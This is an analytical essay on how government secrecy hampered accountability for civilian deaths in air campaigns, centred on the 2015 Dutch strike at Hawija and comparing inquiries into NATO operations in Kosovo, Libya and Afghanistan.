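On 9 June officials showed the Dutch defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, an edited video of 2 minutes and 17 seconds. It showed little of the destruction in the industrial zone and none of the damage to the surrounding neighbourhoods. The Commission still thought she should have seen how unlikely it was that no civilians had died, and should have told parliament in confidence. Instead she misinformed parliament that month about Dutch involvement in strikes that killed civilians.

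### Four years without a name

Dutch legislators kept asking for information. In 2017 the head of the armed forces told them in a closed briefing that prosecutors had looked into four strikes, and in April 2018 the ministry announced that three of these had killed civilians. Neither statement gave a place, a date or a number of deaths. On 18 October 2019 the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC identified the Netherlands as the country that had bombed Hawija.

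The ministry confirmed this in November. TRT World's *Minister confirms Dutch air strikes killed about 70 civilians in Iraq* quotes a letter in which Ank Bijleveld, the new defence minister, put the deaths at about 70, fighters and civilians combined. She also wrote that no civilians lived near the target, which the Commission later contradicted.

The late discovery made it harder to hold anyone responsible. Hennis-Plasschaert had left office in 2017, so legislators instead held a vote of no confidence in Bijleveld, which she narrowly survived. When the Commission later interviewed the people involved, some had forgotten important moments and others contradicted what they had earlier told the military police. For four years, the families in Hawija had not known which government to ask for an apology or money.

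### The Commission and the missing film

In May 2020 parliament voted unanimously for an inquiry, and that November the government appointed the Commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025) held 31 formal interviews, all voluntary, and published its main report on 27 January 2025, more than four years after it was appointed.

American officials gave it limited help. Its members visited the Pentagon and spoke to CENTCOM's targeting experts by video link, but CENTCOM cancelled a planned visit to its own headquarters at the last moment. The American investigation is public only with long passages blacked out.

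The Commission had as much trouble getting information at home. From January 2021, it asked the Dutch defence ministry for all footage of the attack, including footage from a second flight the following morning. Some officers denied that this flight had taken place. In November 2022, the ministry wrote that the footage had shown nothing new and that somebody had recorded over it the next day.

On 24 March 2025, two months after the report came out, the newspaper de Volkskrant quoted an anonymous senior defence official who did not believe this. Three days later the minister, Ruben Brekelmans, announced that his staff had found the film at Leeuwarden air base. A ministry team cataloguing old mission records had already collected it the previous September and sent it to the defence archive in November, while the Commission was still at work. The film, almost four and a half minutes long, shows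 that the explosion had flattened the whole industrial zone and destroyed part of a neighbourhood.

The Commission reopened its inquiry and found in January 2026 that the ministry had been unwilling to provide relevant material, had obstructed the search for the truth and had impeded parliament's oversight to an unacceptable degree.

A separate inquiry under Harm Brouwer, formerly the country's most senior prosecutor, reached milder conclusions. According to Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026), a letter to parliament, Brouwer found no sign that anyone had deliberately hidden the film and blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and bad filing. He thought the film had limited military value because American drones had taken better pictures, but he agreed that the Commission should have had it.

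These two accounts differ on motive, but both accept that the ministry had the film throughout. An outside overseer cannot easily tell whether a ministry has misplaced a record or is withholding it, and the Commission had to rely on the ministry to search its own files. The Commission would have been in a much better position if it had had the right to send in its own archivists and question witnesses under oath.

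Without such powers, overseers depend on leaks and journalists. The press exposed the Dutch role in 2019 and prompted the search for the film in 2025. But reporters find only what a source is willing to reveal, when it suits the source. If the anonymous official had kept quiet, the Commission's first report might still be the final account.

### Which government withheld what

| Information | Who held it back | Result |
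|---|---|---|
| The intelligence behind the target | The United States, which shared it only within the Five Eyes | The Dutch officer judged the strike on trust |
| The American investigation, complete on 25 September 2015 | The United States, until 22 January 2016 | The Dutch waited almost four months for it |
| The commander's suspicion of civilian deaths | The Dutch commander, who left it off the form | Prosecutors started months late |
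| The place, date and death toll | Dutch ministers and senior officials | Parliament and the public learned of them in 2019, after the press report |
| The film from the next morning | The Dutch defence ministry | The Commission wrote its first report without it |
| Papers on the Dutch lack of intelligence | Dutch military intelligence | The Commission received some of them in 2025 |

American secrecy did most of its damage before the bombing, but most of the delay afterwards was due to Dutch secrecy. The ministry could have told parliament that it suspected civilian deaths without waiting for the Americans to finish their investigation. The Commission said that the minister and her senior staff had hidden behind the American inquiries.

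Dutch ministers had to answer for the 2015 Hawija airstrike although they had never been given the intelligence behind it. In January 2026 Brekelmans told local officials and victims' families that the strike had been an error based on "inaccurate intelligence", according to Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits "error" in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike*. Dutch legislators could summon Brekelmans but not the Americans who had selected the target. A junior member that supplies aircraft without access to the intelligence therefore takes the blame for mistakes it cannot detect or fully explain.

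### Reforms and the events of 2026

Some of the Dutch reforms deal with the ministry's own secrecy. Under a 2020 agreement, it must tell parliament within a week if it opens an internal inquiry into suspected civilian deaths. It also checks before, during and after each mission whether it can release more information, and has set up a contact point for reporting civilian casualties.

The ministry has less influence over its allies. Before a coalition begins, it plans to ask its usual partners for letters of intent on matters such as reporting civilian casualties. *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), on a Dutch strike in March 2016, recommends agreements under which partners would tell the Netherlands immediately about any report of civilian deaths from a Dutch strike. Such agreements would help if allies kept to them, but a letter of intent is not binding. Just Security notes that Brekelmans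 expects countries outside the Five Eyes to keep relying on others for intelligence.

Brekelmans visited Hawija on 15 January 2026 and apologised in person. Rijksoverheid's *Minister Brekelmans bij nabestaanden en slachtoffers Hawija* (2026) reports that he set aside another €10 million for projects in the area. The government still considers the strike lawful, and in June it again refused to pay individual victims, according to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026). Relatives of the dead have taken the Dutch state to court, but many other victims of the coalition do not know which state to sue.

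### Casualty figures without a country

Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, found news reports about Hawija from 3 June 2015, the day after the attack. Anyone following the war could therefore know almost at once that many people had died, but outsiders could not find out whose aircraft had carried out the attack.

The coalition's way of reporting casualties made this harder. In April 2017 it added 80 civilian deaths to its total, and American officials told Airwars that other members had caused them. None of the partners that Airwars and *Foreign Policy* contacted accepted responsibility. Under an agreement with its allies, the United States then stopped identifying which later incidents were its own. Had it continued, readers could have attributed the remaining deaths to the few other countries that were bombing. The change kept the allies anonymous, but it also deprived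 Americans of information about their own air force.

Each government could now deflect its parliament's questions. A minister could say that the coalition had investigated a death and published the result, without saying who had caused it. Even if the coalition's total was accurate, a legislator could not use it to find out what one country's pilots had done.

The total was probably far too low as well. The coalition has acknowledged just over 1,400 civilian deaths from its strikes in Iraq and Syria since 2014. Airwars estimates between about 8,200 and 13,250, and even the low end of that range is nearly six times the coalition's figure. Britain, one of the most active members, has admitted to one civilian death, in Syria in 2018.

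Part of the gap may come from Airwars' methods. It works mostly from local news and social media, and could blame the coalition for deaths caused by Iraqi shells or Russian aircraft. The coalition rejected many reports because it could not match them to a strike in its records. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited almost 150 strike sites in northern Iraq to test the official figures. They found that one coalition strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Their sample came from a small area, so it cannot confirm Airwars' total, but it makes the official total very hard to believe.

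### NATO's answers on Kosovo

NATO gave similarly little help to two international inquiries into its air campaigns. In the first, after NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked a committee whether there was enough evidence to open a criminal investigation of NATO personnel. The committee reviewed the whole campaign, which had killed about 500 civilians, and looked closely at five attacks.

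The committee worked mainly from public material, including NATO's press statements, which it tended to assume were honest. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about specific incidents, NATO replied in general terms without addressing them. The committee never spoke to the people who had planned or flown the missions.

In one of the five attacks, an American aircraft hit a passenger train on a bridge at Grdelica and killed at least ten people. The crew fired a second bomb after the first hit the train. The committee could not agree on whether this was reckless, though all its members opposed an investigation. The committee had not heard from the crew, who could have explained what they saw and how much time they had.

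In June 2000 the committee advised against investigating any part of the campaign. It said that in every case either the law was unclear or an investigation was unlikely to produce enough evidence to support charges against senior figures or charges of especially serious crimes. This reasoning is partly circular, because a formal investigation would have given the prosecutor a stronger claim to the missing evidence. But fuller answers from NATO would not have settled the legal doubts, and they might have cleared some of the crews.

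### NATO's answers on Libya

The UN Human Rights Council set up a commission in 2011 to investigate violations by all sides in the Libyan war. It examined 20 NATO air strikes and reported in March 2012 that five of them had killed 60 civilians and injured 55. In two others it found damage to civilian buildings but no sign of a military target.

The worst attack was at Majer on 8 August 2011. The first bombs killed 16 people, and a later one killed 18 more who had come to help. NATO sent the commission written answers and said it had hit legitimate military targets. Its legal adviser also asked the commission to state clearly that NATO had not deliberately attacked civilians or committed war crimes.

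The commission described NATO's campaign as highly precise and saw a clear determination to avoid civilian deaths. But it could not determine from the information NATO provided whether the alliance had taken every necessary precaution in the strikes that killed civilians, and it called for further investigation.

Its report also did not establish which countries had carried out the five strikes. Denmark's armed forces had part of the answer within months, when they concluded internally in 2012 that Danish aircraft had probably taken part in two attacks that outside investigators had linked to the deaths of 14 civilians. The public found out in January 2024, after journalists and Airwars obtained the documents. Because each member stayed silent, NATO could take credit for a careful campaign overall without anyone taking responsibility for the deaths at a particular house.

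### The UN's count in Afghanistan

Outside scrutiny fared better in Afghanistan. From 2007 the UN mission there systematically counted civilian casualties on all sides and regularly published its figures. Its own staff in the country interviewed witnesses and compared several types of source, so it did not depend on NATO for its facts. The mission later slightly revised some of the death counts in its annual reports.

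| Year | All civilian deaths | Caused by Afghan government and international forces | Of these, from air attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,118 | 828 (39 per cent) | 552 |
| 2009 | 2,412 | 596 (25 per cent) | 359 |
| 2010 | 2,777 | 440 (16 per cent) | 171 |
| 2011 | 3,021 | 410 (14 per cent) | 187 |
| 2012 | 2,754 | 316 (11 per cent) | 126 |

Deaths caused by government and international forces fell by more than 60 per cent in four years, and those from air attacks by 77 per cent. Over the same period the NATO-led force more than doubled, from about 55,000 troops in early 2009 to 130,000 in late 2010.

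NATO changed its tactics several times during these years, often soon after an attack caused an outcry. On 22 August 2008 American forces attacked the village of Azizabad. The UN mission announced within days that 90 civilians had died. American officers first put the number at five to seven, but after mobile-phone footage of the bodies appeared, a new military inquiry raised it to 33. In September General David McKiernan, the NATO commander, issued stricter rules on air strikes and home searches. His successor, Stanley McChrystal, tightened them in July 2009. In June 2012, after an air strike killed 18 civilians in Logar province, General John Allen barred air strikes on homes except in self-defence.

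The UN mission's figures may not be the only reason civilian deaths fell. McChrystal had his own reason to act, since he believed that every dead civilian created new enemies. President Hamid Karzai complained loudly about air strikes, and NATO needed his cooperation. Afghan troops also took over more of the fighting, and a harsh winter slowed it in early 2012. The mission may also have missed some deaths in night raids, which were hard to investigate.

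American and allied aircraft released about 5,000 weapons in 2010, almost exactly as many as in 2008, yet deaths from air attacks fell by more than two-thirds. The tighter rules are the most likely explanation. The UN's reports seem to have contributed by making it hard for NATO to deny the problem, and by giving commanders an independent figure to compare with the one from the tracking unit NATO set up in 2008.

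### Detainees and torture

The evidence is stronger for prisoners. NATO forces regularly handed captured suspects to the Afghan authorities. Between October 2010 and August 2011, the UN mission interviewed 379 detainees in 47 prisons and police stations. Afghanistan's intelligence service had held 273 of them in connection with the war, and the mission found that 46 per cent of this group had been tortured.

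The UN mission showed its findings to NATO before publishing them in October 2011. In September, NATO stopped transferring prisoners to 16 places named in the draft and gave the UN's findings as its reason. It later began inspecting those sites and training their staff. Governments also had a legal motive, because international law forbids handing a prisoner to someone likely to torture him.

The change improved NATO's compliance with the law more than it improved the treatment of prisoners. In a second round, from October 2011 to October 2012, the UN mission interviewed 635 detainees held in connection with the war and found that more than half had suffered torture or ill-treatment. The rate had fallen in intelligence service custody but risen in police custody. NATO had resumed transfers to most of the 16 places, but it suspended some of those transfers again.

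The UN mission had several advantages over the inquiries into Kosovo and Libya. It worked during the war, returned to the same questions every year and could raise a problem privately before publishing it. Its staff could reach many witnesses, whereas nobody could safely investigate in Hawija while Islamic State held the town. But the mission rarely identified which country's forces had caused a particular death. Although it could press the coalition to change its rules, it could not tell a Dutch or Danish legislator what that country's own troops had done.
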